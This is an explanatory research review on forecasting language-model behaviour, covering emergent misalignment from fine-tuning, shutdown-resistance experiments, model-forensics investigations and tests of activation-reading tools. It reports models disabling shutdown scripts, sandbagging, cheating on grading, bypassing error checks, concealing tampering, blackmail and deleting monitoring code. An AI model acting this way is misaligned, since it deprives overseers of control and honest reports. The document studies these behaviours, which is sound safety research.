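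Results from other models predicted spillover about twice as well as forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic. Claude had the trait definitions and test questions but no experimental results, and the researchers used the same Claude forecasts for all three models. Predictions based on other models also had an advantage because the models were trained on the same 50 examples. If the cooperation examples had a submissive tone, every model could have picked it up, and a prediction based on other models would be right for a reason that has little to do with cooperation. Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of the examples from the effect of the model.

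The average change from training on other traits is an even more useful comparison because it ignores which trait the researchers were raising, and it still reached 0.58. Much of the spillover is therefore a general drift that follows almost any fine-tuning. In Qwen3.5-9B, the drift was towards the base version, with a correlation of 0.88 across traits, as if fine-tuning had undone part of the training that made the model an assistant. Some of the agreement between models may be shared drift.

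Fine-tuning for some harmless-looking traits had worrying side effects in all three models. Fine-tuning for cooperation increased compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 standard deviations of the transformed scores on average, and fine-tuning a model to claim sentience increased self-preservation by 1.10. A developer could not reliably have found such links by fine-tuning for the harmful trait and looking at what else changed, because the effect of fine-tuning for one trait on another correlated at only 0.18 with the effect in the reverse direction.

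Hunter and colleagues conclude that the persona selection model is partly right. Traits formed the same three clusters in all the models, and these clusters partly resemble human personality. But if training simply selected a character, the side effects should depend little on the training method, which is hard to reconcile with the correlation of 0.42 between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. However, each combination of trait, method and model had only one run, so random variation between runs may have lowered the correlation.

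### Harmful models that describe themselves as aligned

A consistent harmful persona ought to show in what a model writes about itself as well as in its advice. Weckauff and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 32B on six harmful datasets. They then described an aligned and a misaligned AI system to each fine-tuned model and asked which one it resembled more.

Models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or advice on extreme sports chose the misaligned description in 96 to 100 per cent of trials. Models trained on insecure code, legal advice or security advice chose the aligned description every time. Yet over ten attempts at each of 350 questions, these three gave at least one harmful answer to 65, 92 and 97 per cent of the questions respectively. They also tended not to identify their harmful answers as their own. When the insecure-code model had to pick its own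 answer from a pair, it picked correctly 97 per cent of the time if its answer was harmless and 14 per cent if it was very harmful.

The result counts against a single persona that governs everything a misaligned model does, and it also limits how well self-description can predict behaviour. A malicious persona might lie about itself, but if the hypothesis allows for that, it fits either answer, and nobody could have used it to predict which three models would choose the aligned description. In a preliminary analysis, Weckauff and colleagues found that the directions for harmful behaviour and for self-assessment were nearly perpendicular in every model, so fine-tuning could change one and leave the other largely unchanged.

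### Similarity to the training data

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that a fine-tuned model misbehaves most on prompts that the original model already represented as similar to the training data, and that this explains the spread without a persona. They recorded the original model's activations at the end of each prompt and measured their cosine distance from the average activation for the training prompts. They then fine-tuned the model and scored how evil its answers were.

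Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73, so prompts further from the training data tended to produce less harmful answers. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07. Unlike the probit line, this forecast can identify the prompts most at risk, and it doesn't require a harmful model to start from. The −0.73 figure probably overstates the relationship, because Li and colleagues report the layer with the best correlation for each combination and averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts with similar distances. In the three datasets of bad advice, though not in insecure code, prompts near the training data were also more open-ended, so distance may partly measure how much room a prompt leaves for a harmful answer.

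The similarity account also explains why the form of the data matters. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice, without changing the content, misalignment fell in every case, by an average of 52.5 per cent. The internal directions depended on the form too. In an Olmo model, the misalignment directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, while those from medical advice and insecure code had a cosine similarity of −0.04. Ablating the insecure-code direction in the model trained on medical advice increased its misalignment. Nadaf found that three harmful models shifted in nearly the same direction, but all three were trained on bad advice, so the similarity account also predicts this agreement.

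Some of the evidence on rates also fits ordinary generalisation. Earlier researchers found the same kind of probit line for accuracy in classification tasks, where no persona is involved. Mukherjee and colleagues also fine-tuned a model to answer questions about Wikipedia passages and tested it on texts from other sources and in other languages. The slope again fell as they moved the training to later layers.

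The two explanations can both be partly true. A persona subspace could carry the harmful behaviour while similarity to the training data determines which prompts activate it. That would fit Nadaf's results, where the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers almost half the time to some questions and never to others. Distance might also allow a forecast for an untested area, which the probit line does not provide. If similarity drives the spread, pairs of areas that lie closer together in the original model should show more spread when the rate in the training area is the same. Mukherjee and colleagues did not test this.

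## Finding the motive behind a suspicious action

Suppose an AI company catches its coding agent deleting code that monitors the agent's actions. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* uses a case like this to explain why the company needs to know the motive. The agent may have been confused and only trying to make the program faster, in which case a simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a person approves them would probably be enough. But if the agent meant to escape monitoring, it would find a way around the filter, and the company should also worry about sabotage in situations that look nothing like the first one.

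Several motives could explain the same action. A model might disable a script that is about to shut it down because it is confused about its instructions, has a drive to finish its task, or has a drive to survive. Each explanation leads to a different prediction about when the model will do it again.

### Shutdown resistance

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials in which Palisade Research, an organisation that studies AI risks, tested whether thirteen language models would resist being shut down. Each model worked through simple problems, running a command to get the next one. Partway through, it was told that the next command would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

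Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism. Some did so in up to 97 per cent of trials, even though the prompt told them not to interfere with it. The rate varied greatly between models and depended on how strongly and clearly the prompt stated the instruction. Models obeyed it less often when it was in the system prompt, which is surprising because developers normally put their most important instructions there. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that most of the results for twelve of the thirteen models could well be evidence against widespread shutdown resistance.

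Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined the motive in a similar environment, with 1,000 runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro for each version of the prompt. When the prompt did not mention shutdown in advance, the model complied at once in only 7 per cent of runs, though saving its answers or looking at a file before complying counted as a failure. When the prompt gave advance warning and told the model to allow the shutdown, compliance rose to 84 per cent. In the remaining runs, the model always wrote in its reasoning that it had to finish the maths task or avoid losing its progress. In 89 per cent of them, it also wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle.

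The researchers then told the model that allowing shutdown took priority over every other instruction, and compliance rose to 100 per cent. It stayed there when they added that the model would be wiped and replaced by a newer one. Compliance was also 100 per cent under the original instructions if the shutdown came after the model had finished the task. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied every time in the same three tests, with 500 runs each. Google DeepMind concludes that unclear instructions explain the resistance better than a survival drive, although the results do not rule out a mild preference for self-preservation.

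The threat to wipe the model is a weaker test than it seems. The researchers added it only to the prompt that already produced full compliance, so a clear instruction may have outweighed a mild preference. Adding it to the prompt with 84 per cent compliance would have been a more sensitive test.

Palisade's own clarified prompts reduced resistance but did not eliminate it. In Google DeepMind's tests, they also worked less well than DeepMind's wording. Palisade's researchers agree that models resist largely to complete tasks, and say they never claimed that models have a survival drive. They add that, with so many possible prompts, somebody can always find one that removes a particular behaviour. Such a prompt may help identify a cause, but it does not show how often the behaviour will occur under the prompts people actually write.

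### What each motive predicts

A drive to complete tasks might be dangerous in itself. In the discussion below Google DeepMind's post, one commenter argued that avoiding shutdown helps with almost any goal. A capable model could therefore work this out anew in each task, without any lasting wish to survive. It could reach other harmful conclusions in the same way, and an instruction about shutdown would not block those.

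A reply in the same discussion distinguished between a goal that comes from the prompt and one that the model carries between contexts. If the goal comes from the prompt, developers can add a limit that always takes precedence, which makes the model much easier to control. The two sides disagree about whether such limits can be general. The commenter predicted that telling the model to obey the user's intent would not stop the resistance unless the prompt also mentioned shutdown. Testing this would not settle the disagreement, because the reply accepted the prediction but attributed the failure to the strangeness of the situation, in which the model can't tell what the user intends.

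Other tests could separate the explanations. The table shows what each explanation predicts, assuming a drive is strong enough to have a visible effect.

| Setting | Unclear instructions | Drive to finish tasks | Drive to survive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shutdown comes after the task (tested) | Complies | Complies | Resists |
| Prompt gives shutdown clear priority (tested) | Complies | Resists if the drive outweighs the instruction | Resists if the drive outweighs the instruction |
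| Priority is unclear, and somebody will wipe the model (untested) | Resists as before | Resists as before | Resists more |
| Training supplies the unfinished goal, and the prompt gives shutdown clear priority (untested) | Complies | Resists if the goal outweighs the instruction | Resists if the drive outweighs the instruction, whatever the goal |

The results in the first two settings are strong evidence against a powerful survival drive in the three models tested. They also show that a clear instruction can outweigh a task that comes from the prompt. They provide little evidence about goals that come from training, and one of the Google DeepMind investigators expected shutdown resistance to be stronger with such goals. Newer models would need their own tests, because the three tested date from 2025 and Palisade found large differences between models.

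### A protocol for investigating motives

Singh, Kroiz and colleagues (2026) turned this kind of investigation into a general method, which they call model incrimination or model forensics. Researchers first check that the behaviour is not an accident of the test setup. They then read many of the model's reasoning traces, the text it writes before acting, and list possible motives. The traces need not be accurate, because at this stage they only supply hypotheses. They test each hypothesis with prompt edits, which can include changes to the files that the model reads. (*Would this change your answer?* (2026) automates prompt-edit experiments at scale.)

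Nobody knows the true motive in these cases, so the result can't be checked against it. The group's paper, *Model Incrimination* (2026), instead looks for independent experiments that support the same conclusion. It presents six environments in which models do something concerning. The table summarises six investigations from the paper and the group's posts.

| Task | Suspicious action | Model | Suggested explanation |
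| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Improve an email to investors | Discloses the company's surveillance work | Kimi K2.5 | Several motives, mainly ethical concern |
| Take a maths test and report anything suspicious | Conceals that an earlier copy of the model tampered with the test | DeepSeek R1 | Consistency with the earlier copy |
| Find a secret number from unreliable hints | Reads the number from a file | Kimi K2 Thinking | Early reasoning about the rules and grading leads to cheating |
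| Take an arithmetic test | Deliberately gives wrong answers | DeepSeek R1 | Confusion about what the user wants |
| Add an automatic error check to a software library | Bypasses the check instead of fixing the errors it finds | Kimi K2 Thinking | Avoidance of effort |
| Write a prompt that improves another model's maths | Puts the answers to the practice problems in the prompt | Kimi K2 Thinking | Poor judgement |

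The arithmetic test looked like self-preservation, but models deliberately underperformed far less once the user's intention was clear. According to a file, developers would not deploy a model that scored above 50 per cent and would remove some of its knowledge. DeepSeek R1 underperformed on purpose in 60.5 per cent of runs, but its reasoning traces showed confusion about whether the user wanted a low score. After Singh and colleagues edited the prompt and the file to clarify this, the rate fell to 4.2 per cent for R1 and from 31.6 per cent to zero for o3.

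Edits like these can change more than researchers intend. One edit removed a sentence about deciding whether to deploy the model, and another moved the consequences into a list of changes marked as removed. Both may have made the threat less prominent as well as making the instructions clearer. Singh and colleagues call this the main difficulty with the method, and read new traces after each edit to see how the model interpreted the change.

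*If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten cases, including shutdown resistance, in which a closer look at alarming behaviour suggested a more benign explanation. In one of them, Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate fell from 86 to 18 per cent when an instruction to consider its "ability to continue pursuing your goals" was removed. The list shows that benign explanations are common enough to check for, but not how common they are, because the cases were chosen to make this point. An explanation for most of a behaviour may also not cover the rest, such as the 18 per cent of blackmail that remained.

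### The email-disclosure case

In the most detailed investigation, Kimi K2.5 had to improve an email in which a company in Myanmar asked investors for money. A legal review in the company's files showed that its main client, a government security agency, used the company's product for mass surveillance of an ethnic minority. Kimi disclosed this in the email in 65 per cent of runs. In other runs, it refused the task or improved the email without mentioning the surveillance. Another model, DeepSeek V3.2, never disclosed it.

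When Singh and colleagues replaced the surveillance material with something harmless, disclosure fell to zero, so the material was necessary for the behaviour. In some runs, Kimi wrote that the situation might be a test. The researchers left these runs out of the main analysis, but Kimi behaved almost identically in them. They then edited the possible reasons for disclosure one at a time.

| Edit | Disclosure rate |
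| --- | --- |
| None | 65% |
| Product monitors vehicles instead of people | 35% |
| Prompt no longer mentions that the workflow is automated and rarely reviewed | 51% |
| Review states that investors face no risk | 54% |
| Review states that the operations are lawful | 56% |
| Prompt warns that disclosure would probably put the company out of business | 57% |
| Company is in Sweden instead of Myanmar | 59% |
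| Several major factors removed together | about 3% |

Removing the ethical content had the largest effect in this set, about twice that of the next edit. But no single edit came close to stopping the disclosures, which suggests that Kimi disclosed for several reasons, some of which could substitute for others. A developer who tested each factor separately could therefore miss one that mattered, such as the country. Changing Myanmar to Sweden in the original version lowered disclosure by only 6 points, which could be chance. After the researchers had removed several other reasons, including the cue that the company was misrepresenting its business, the same change lowered it from 19 to 3 per cent.

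The recipient affected disclosure even more than the ethical content did. With the same surveillance material, Kimi disclosed it in 88 per cent of emails to the company's board, 65 per cent of those to new investors and 56 per cent of those to a potential buyer, but in 29 per cent of those to a reporter, 23 per cent to a regulator and 11 per cent to landlords. Singh and colleagues infer that Kimi was mainly protecting people with a financial stake, since a purely ethical objection should have led to more even rates. A less specific explanation is that a warning about surveillance fits an email about buying shares better than one to a landlord. Either way, the assumption that Kimi discloses because of ethical concerns is a poor basis for predicting what it will write to a regulator.

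The effect of the law also depended on the setting. The researchers wrote two more scenarios that they considered unethical but possibly legal. In one, a company helped find new nicotine users among young adults, and stating that its operations were lawful lowered disclosure by at most 9 points. In the other, a company monitored people whom the government wanted to move for a building project. There, a general statement of lawfulness lowered disclosure from 62 to 33 per cent, while a statement that cited specific laws lowered it only to 46 per cent. Singh and colleagues don't know why the general statement had such a large effect. Nobody could have used the original email to forecast how much weight Kimi would give to legality in the monitoring scenario.

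### Stated reasons and measured causes

Singh and colleagues also had Kimi justify its changes to the email. When it disclosed the surveillance, it cited investor protection in 100 per cent of its justifications, legal compliance in 97 per cent and ethical concerns in 84 per cent. The corresponding edits lowered disclosure by 11, 9 and 30 points respectively. Kimi cited ethical concerns least often of the three, although they had the largest measured effect. The researchers suggest that it over-reported reasons that sound like obligations.

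The comparison doesn't prove that the justifications were false. Investor protection could have contributed to every disclosure and still have had a small measured effect, if the other reasons were usually enough on their own. The edits also differed in strength. The ethical edit removed the monitoring of people from the story, while the legal edit only added a statement that a reader might doubt.

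The answers also depended on how the researchers asked. When they had Kimi rank its five most important motives, it most often put human rights first, which agreed with the edits. When they asked 70 runs that had disclosed the problem to choose between protecting investors and holding the company accountable, all 70 chose protecting investors, which agreed with the differences between recipients. Forced choices seem to have been more informative than open justifications here, but a developer would have had to run the edits to know which answers to trust.

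### Whether there is a motive to find

Wijk and Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigated the OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face in July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the agents seemed mainly motivated by learning how an automated scorer graded their tasks, not by stealing the answers. According to Greenblatt's summary, the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, but the investigation did not cover whether they would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

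All these investigations assume there is a motive to find. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* discusses the objection, which it credits largely to Jack Lindsey, that a model may have no coherent, human-like motives. One part of the network could drive an action while another represents a negative judgement of it, and the model's beliefs could differ from one token to the next. Asking for the motive would then be a mistake, because the model would have only a collection of patterns that different contexts bring out.

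It is hard to see a fixed attitude to cheating in Kimi K2 Thinking's results on the secret-number task. The model cheated in 76.8 per cent of runs. When Singh and colleagues asked it after a cheating run whether reading the file had been legitimate, it said yes about 80 per cent of the time, but it never said yes when they asked the same question about somebody else. Small differences at the start of its reasoning also changed how often it cheated, from 38 per cent of continuations after one opening paragraph to 65 per cent after another.

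The group replies to the objection by defining a motive as a simple factor that helps to explain behaviour across a variety of contexts. How widely each factor does this can then be tested. The error-checking task best supports this approach. Kimi K2 Thinking bypassed the check in 13 per cent of runs, and its traces contained complaints about the work involved. If it was avoiding effort, it should bypass the check less often when there are fewer errors to fix, and it did. If it had mistakenly thought that it should leave the errors alone, it should sometimes have given that advice when asked about the situation in the third person, but it never did.

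The researchers also tested whether Kimi knew that the user would object. They let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. They expected that a model with something to hide would choose the narrower review more often after taking the shortcut. Kimi did not, but they treat this as weak evidence because the model might have suspected a test or misunderstood the choice.

DeepSeek R1 concealed the tampering in 46.9 per cent of runs when an earlier copy of itself was responsible, and in 7.4 per cent when a whistleblowing developer was. The same preference appeared when the reason for tampering changed from weapons to surveillance or to the model's own retirement. But concealment fell sharply when Singh and colleagues deleted one line from the earlier copy's note, "I hope you understand why I did this." R1's apparent wish for consistency seems to generalise across reasons for tampering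 but to depend heavily on an appeal that most situations would not contain.

In DeepSeek V3.2, the effect of who had tampered depended on the reason for the tampering. The researchers say they would have little confidence in forecasting its behaviour for a new combination of culprit and reason. They suggest that such forecasts could measure how well investigators understand a motive, but they had not yet made any in the tampering case.

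## Predicting the effect of prompt edits with and without access to activations

An investigator who understands why a model did something should be able to predict what it will do when the prompt changes. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong, Kantamneni and Marks collected more than a thousand such prediction problems for each of two language models. Predictors that could read the conversation and query the model's activations did no better than predictors that could read only the conversation.

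The test relies on counterfactual simulatability, which counts an explanation of a model's behaviour as good if it lets a reader predict what the model would do with an altered input. Researchers can score an explanation without knowing the true cause of the behaviour, by running the model on the altered input and comparing its output with the prediction. An explanation in this sense is a claim about behaviour and need not describe the network's computation.

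### From an odd response to a tested explanation

Karvonen and colleagues automated the search for explanations with a system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain an animation script containing the function randomNum(max, min), which returns `Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min`. With a max of 10 and a min of 2, the function multiplies a random fraction by 10, rounds down to a whole number from 0 to 9, and adds 2, so it returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma traced these steps correctly but gave the range as 2 to 9.

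CHIVE first samples 30 responses to each prompt, with most prompts drawn from WildChat, a collection of real conversations. An investigator model, Claude Opus 4.6, then screens the responses for unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30 per cent of the time. For each case it writes a yes-or-no question, such as whether the response misstates a function's range. The wording then stays fixed, and another model answers the question for every response. In this example, Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses.

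Next, the investigator tests possible causes with 5 to 15 prompt edits.

| Version of the prompt | Responses with the error (approximate) |
| --- | --- |
| Original, with parameters max and min | 87% |
| Parameters a and b | 3% |
| Parameters a and min | 17% |
| Parameters max and offset | 7% |
| Parameters upper and lower | 57% |
| Function alone, without the rest of the script | 93% |
| Added comment on what the parameters really do | 73% |
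| Request to look for bugs in the function | 43% |

Finally, a separate judge scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation, and CHIVE keeps only cases with high scores. Here the explanation is that a pair of names suggesting an upper and a lower bound overrides Gemma's arithmetic.

The renaming experiments support this well, but the investigator's report also lists the idea that Gemma was avoiding criticism of the code as refuted. This is questionable, because asking for bugs halved the error rate. Karvonen and colleagues expect many explanations to be partly wrong, so they score predictors only on the measured outcomes of edits.

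Each item scored is a claim that a particular edit would change the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. It counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. With 30 responses per version, the standard error of a difference between two rates can reach 13 points, so the gap between the thresholds means that few labels depend on sampling noise. The gap also makes the task easier than real forecasting, because it excludes edits with moderate effects, like the request to look for bugs. The false claims are plausible, since the investigator thought those edits worth trying. After removing vague mechanisms, edits that changed several things at once and results that did not repeat, the researchers had 1,294 claims about Gemma and 1,497 about Qwen3-8B.

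### Three ways to read activations

The main predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, received the transcript (the original prompt and response) and one claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In the transcript-only baseline, it had no other information. In the other conditions, it could also send up to five queries to one of three tools that read the activations of the model under study.

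An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. Opus chose a segment of the transcript and wrote the question.

A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in words without needing a question. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, explain that it consists of two models trained together. A verbaliser V turns an activation h into a text, and a reconstructor R tries to recover the activation from that text alone. Training reduces the error

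‖h − R(V(h))‖²

so the text has to carry information about the activation. But this objective does not require the text to be a useful explanation. The verbaliser could also do well by repeating the passage that the model had just read.

The third tool was a sparse autoencoder. For each token that Opus selected, it returned the 15 most active features with their labels.

Karvonen and colleagues let the predictors read activations but not change them. A predictor that could steer the model or edit the prompt would more or less be running the experiment whose result it was supposed to predict.

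### No gain over the transcript

The table gives AUROCs for the claims about Gemma, including two replications with predictors from other companies.

| Information available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

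None of the nine combinations beat its own baseline, and Gemini did much worse with two of the tools. The tools did not help with Qwen3-8B either, even when it reasoned before answering. In that case the transcript included the reasoning and the baseline rose to 0.87.

The researchers tried hard to find a setting where the tools would help. When they changed the number of queries or tokens, Opus's score differed from the baseline by between −0.012 and +0.004, and every confidence interval included zero. For short transcripts, they gave Opus the autoencoder's description of every token, in case it had been choosing the wrong tokens. They also had another model, Claude Fable 5, optimise the prompts and settings for each tool overnight. Restoring all the claims they had filtered out did not change the conclusion. All four researchers had helped develop activation oracles, so they had no obvious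 reason to want this result.

Some effects may be impossible to predict without running the edit, so it is unclear how much higher a predictor could have scored on these claims.

### What the tool outputs left out

The tools did influence the predictions, sometimes for the better. In one case, Gemma recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The prompt edit added that the chatbot must reply in natural language. The autoencoder's descriptions contained no sign that Gemma distinguished models that generate text from models that don't, so Opus lowered its probability that the edit would matter from 0.50 to 0.25. This made its prediction more accurate, because Gemma kept making the same kind of recommendation after the edit.

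In another case, a user asked what goals streamers set on Twitch, a video site, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user had not mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from a default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xqc is one. Opus therefore lowered its probability from 0.56 to 0.32 that changing the default would affect the behaviour, but the change eliminated it.

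Karvonen and colleagues found that the autoencoder's outputs almost always described both the cue and the behaviour but hardly ever the causal link between them. Among 479 claims in which the edit changed Gemma's behaviour, the outputs Opus received stated the link explicitly in only three, or 0.6 per cent. Searching the descriptions of every token raised the figure to 1.2 per cent.

Weaker hints were more common, appearing for 47 per cent of true claims and 30 per cent of false ones, but most repeated what the transcript already showed. Adding the frequency of these hints to the transcript-only predictions raised AUROC by 0.001. The tools also made Opus more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. With the autoencoder, Opus's accuracy fell from 73 to 63 per cent on true claims and rose from 74 to 81 per cent on false ones.

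Activations from the original prompt may not contain the information needed to predict an edit's effect. They record what the network computed for that prompt, but the effect depends on what it would compute for the edited one. In their counterfactual simulation, Huang and colleagues avoided this difficulty by reading activations from the new input.

Bazzani and Mossing found some support for this explanation. They gave Qwen3-8B 30 exam questions with a mark beside each correct option, then a question with the mark beside a wrong one. When Qwen chose the wrong option, they tested whether an autoencoder's description of the mark showed that the mark had caused the mistake. Their changes to the autoencoder improved results on most of their other tests but not on this one. Training it beyond the first 100 steps didn't help on this test either. They suggest that activations may carry little information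 about counterfactuals. However, a description of one activation may also be too limited to show the cause. Karvonen and colleagues leave open whether better tools could find the link or whether researchers would have to analyse the network's weights.

### Why the tools do better on fine-tuned models

The researchers chose these tools because the tools had worked in auditing games, in which an investigator looks for a behaviour that someone has deliberately trained into a model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* describes one such test, in which agents with an autoencoder outperformed the baselines at investigating an intentionally misaligned model.

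A planted behaviour often leaves content in the activations that is absent from the prompt. If a model is keeping a secret word, an investigator can look for a concept that is active just before the response but appears nowhere in the conversation. Under the formal definitions in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a monitor with access to activations can outperform a transcript monitor only on information that the activations contain and the input does not, such as a fine-tuned secret. In most of the CHIVE cases, the cause is an ordinary, visible part of the prompt, and the difficulty is knowing which part matters. Success at finding planted secrets is therefore poor evidence that a tool will help in these cases.

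### What this means for system cards

Anthropic often uses such tools in its system cards, the reports it publishes about new models. When studying Claude Opus 4.8, for example, researchers used natural-language autoencoders to find cases where the model seemed to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor the response mentioned. Karvonen and colleagues give several reasons why their negative result might not apply to this kind of work.

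One reason is that most of the CHIVE behaviours are simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in stories. A network may have clearer representations of something more sophisticated, such as fooling a grader, but these experiments provide no evidence for this. When Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to mark suspected tests, similar tools predicted the mark only moderately well.

System cards also tend to make claims about what a model believed rather than what would have changed its behaviour. Such claims are useful for detecting a state such as concealment, which can justify a closer look whether or not it causes the behaviour, but they are less useful for prediction. Karvonen and colleagues point out that learning a model considered a permissions bypass legitimate is reassuring only if the model would have held back had it thought otherwise, which is a counterfactual claim.

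Investigators can also focus on unusually specific or surprising outputs, which may be more informative than the average output in the CHIVE test. But choosing the most striking of many outputs can select errors, and the outputs of natural-language autoencoders often contain false claims.

Some researchers defend the tools as a source of hypotheses that other methods can test. Karvonen and colleagues checked this with four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had revealed the cause of a behaviour. They described each behaviour, but not its cause, to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 and asked for five guesses at the cause. In every case, each model included the published cause in its first three guesses in at least 60 per cent of attempts. The researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier, but the result still suggests that the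 tool was not needed to think of these hypotheses.

In a comment on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, the forum version of the announcement, one of the researchers (apparently Marks) makes a better argument for the tools, which is that they should be most useful where prompt edits are impractical. For instance, a model might refrain from seriously harming somebody only because it recognises a test, and it is very hard to write a realistic test that gives it the chance to do such harm. CHIVE excludes these cases by design, because its answers come from prompt edits. The negative result therefore does not show that the tools fail in these cases, but a developer who relies on them there cannot directly check their accuracy.

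Experiments can partly fill this gap. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that the autoencoder's measure of evaluation awareness moved in the expected direction when researchers steered the model or made prompts more realistic. This shows that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and deployment, but not how much that state affects behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues advise treating causal claims from these tools as only suggestive. They also recommend that system cards separate what a tool revealed from what a reader could have inferred from the transcript.

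### Training models on the experiments

The same experiments were more useful as training data. Karvonen and colleagues showed a model its own transcript and a claim about an edit, and trained it to answer yes or no. They used about 37,000 claims for Qwen3-8B and 40,000 for Qwen3.5-397B. The larger model also served as its own investigator, so its training did not depend on a more capable model.

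They then tested both models on a kind of edit they had not targeted in training. Each prompt contained a hint, either a user's opinion about who was at fault in a personal dispute or a suggested answer to an exam question. The model had to predict whether removing the hint would change its answer. In the table, the first number in each cell is the percentage of yes predictions when removing the hint did change the answer, and the second is the percentage when it did not.

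| Model and hint | Before training | After training | Opus 4.8 reading the transcript |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 100 / 100 | 82 / 9 | 67 / 12 |
| Qwen3-8B, exam answer | 99 / 99 | 83 / 53 | 75 / 10 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 0 / 0 | 11 / 0 | 32 / 3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, exam answer | 19 / 1 | 45 / 1 | 62 / 3 |

Training helped, but the answers still need calibration. The larger model answered no in most cases where an opinion had changed its verdict, and the smaller one gave many false positives on exam questions. Both models also improved on new CHIVE claims, including claims from conversations in which an automated auditor led the model through safety-related scenarios. On these claims, their AUROCs were within 0.03 of Opus's.

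The models seem to have learned regularities in how a particular model responds to prompt edits, rather than how to inspect themselves. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same data about Qwen, then on the same data about Llama. In both cases, the other model predicted the effects of the edits as well as the model that the data described. Any model of similar ability could apparently learn these regularities from the same records.

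A careful reader can still miss some of those regularities. On the unfiltered claims, the trained models beat Opus by 0.015 and 0.033, mostly on claims with a vague mechanism. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reuses CHIVE for a harder task, training an observer to predict how often a behaviour occurs after an edit instead of answering yes or no.

Training a model to write out its explanation worked less well. The explanations helped weaker models predict the effects of edits but misled stronger ones, because they were specific, confident and often wrong.

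### When a model's explanation of its answer helps

Untrained models can give useful explanations in a more structured setting. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets, on topics such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. In most of the datasets, each question described a person by a short list of characteristics and had two possible answers, and the two questions in a pair differed in at most two characteristics. Five other models predicted each tested model's answer to the second question from its answer to the first, with and without its explanation.

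The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement an explanation delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If an explanation raised accuracy from 70 to 79 per cent, it would remove 9 of the 30 points of error, a gain of 30 per cent. The measured gains ranged from 11 to 37 per cent, depending on the model, and were well below the noise ceiling. For Qwen3-32B, the gain was 35.6 per cent and the ceiling was 77.8 per cent.

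Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation was better in all five families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9 per cent with their own explanations and 31.7 per cent with those of other models. Roughly nine-tenths of the benefit therefore came from having a plausible explanation of the answer, regardless of which model wrote it. Mayne and colleagues attribute the remainder to privileged self-knowledge. Part of it may come from a model's access to its own written reasoning, although the Gemma models, which don't write out reasoning first, also had a small advantage.

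Some explanations were also much worse than the average. Between 5 and 15 per cent were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors were wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it avoided active measures. But when the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men.

In the CHIVE cases, by contrast, explanations from the untrained Qwen models did not help any of five predictors, including fairly weak ones. One likely reason is the type of question. An explanation of a medical prediction can name the few characteristics that mattered, and the next question changes one or two of them, whereas almost any detail of an open-ended prompt could have caused the behaviour. CHIVE also selects behaviour that looks unexpected, so it probably favours cases in which the obvious explanation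 is wrong. In one such case, Qwen3-8B had to choose two programmes from a list of 14 for a story. It always included *Phineas and Ferb* and cited the show's popularity in its reasoning. When the investigator moved the show from first place to last, Qwen chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

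## Traits, values and self-descriptions as predictors

A model's explanation of one answer can at best help predict its answers to similar questions. If a general description, such as "this model is cautious" or "this model values human life above money", held everywhere, a developer could measure the trait or value once and predict behaviour in any setting. Whether it holds depends on how much of the behaviour comes from the model, the situation, and the interaction between the two.

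### Splitting behaviour into its sources

Personality psychologists ask the same question about people. Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, draw on that research and write behaviour as

Y = τ + s(X) + ε

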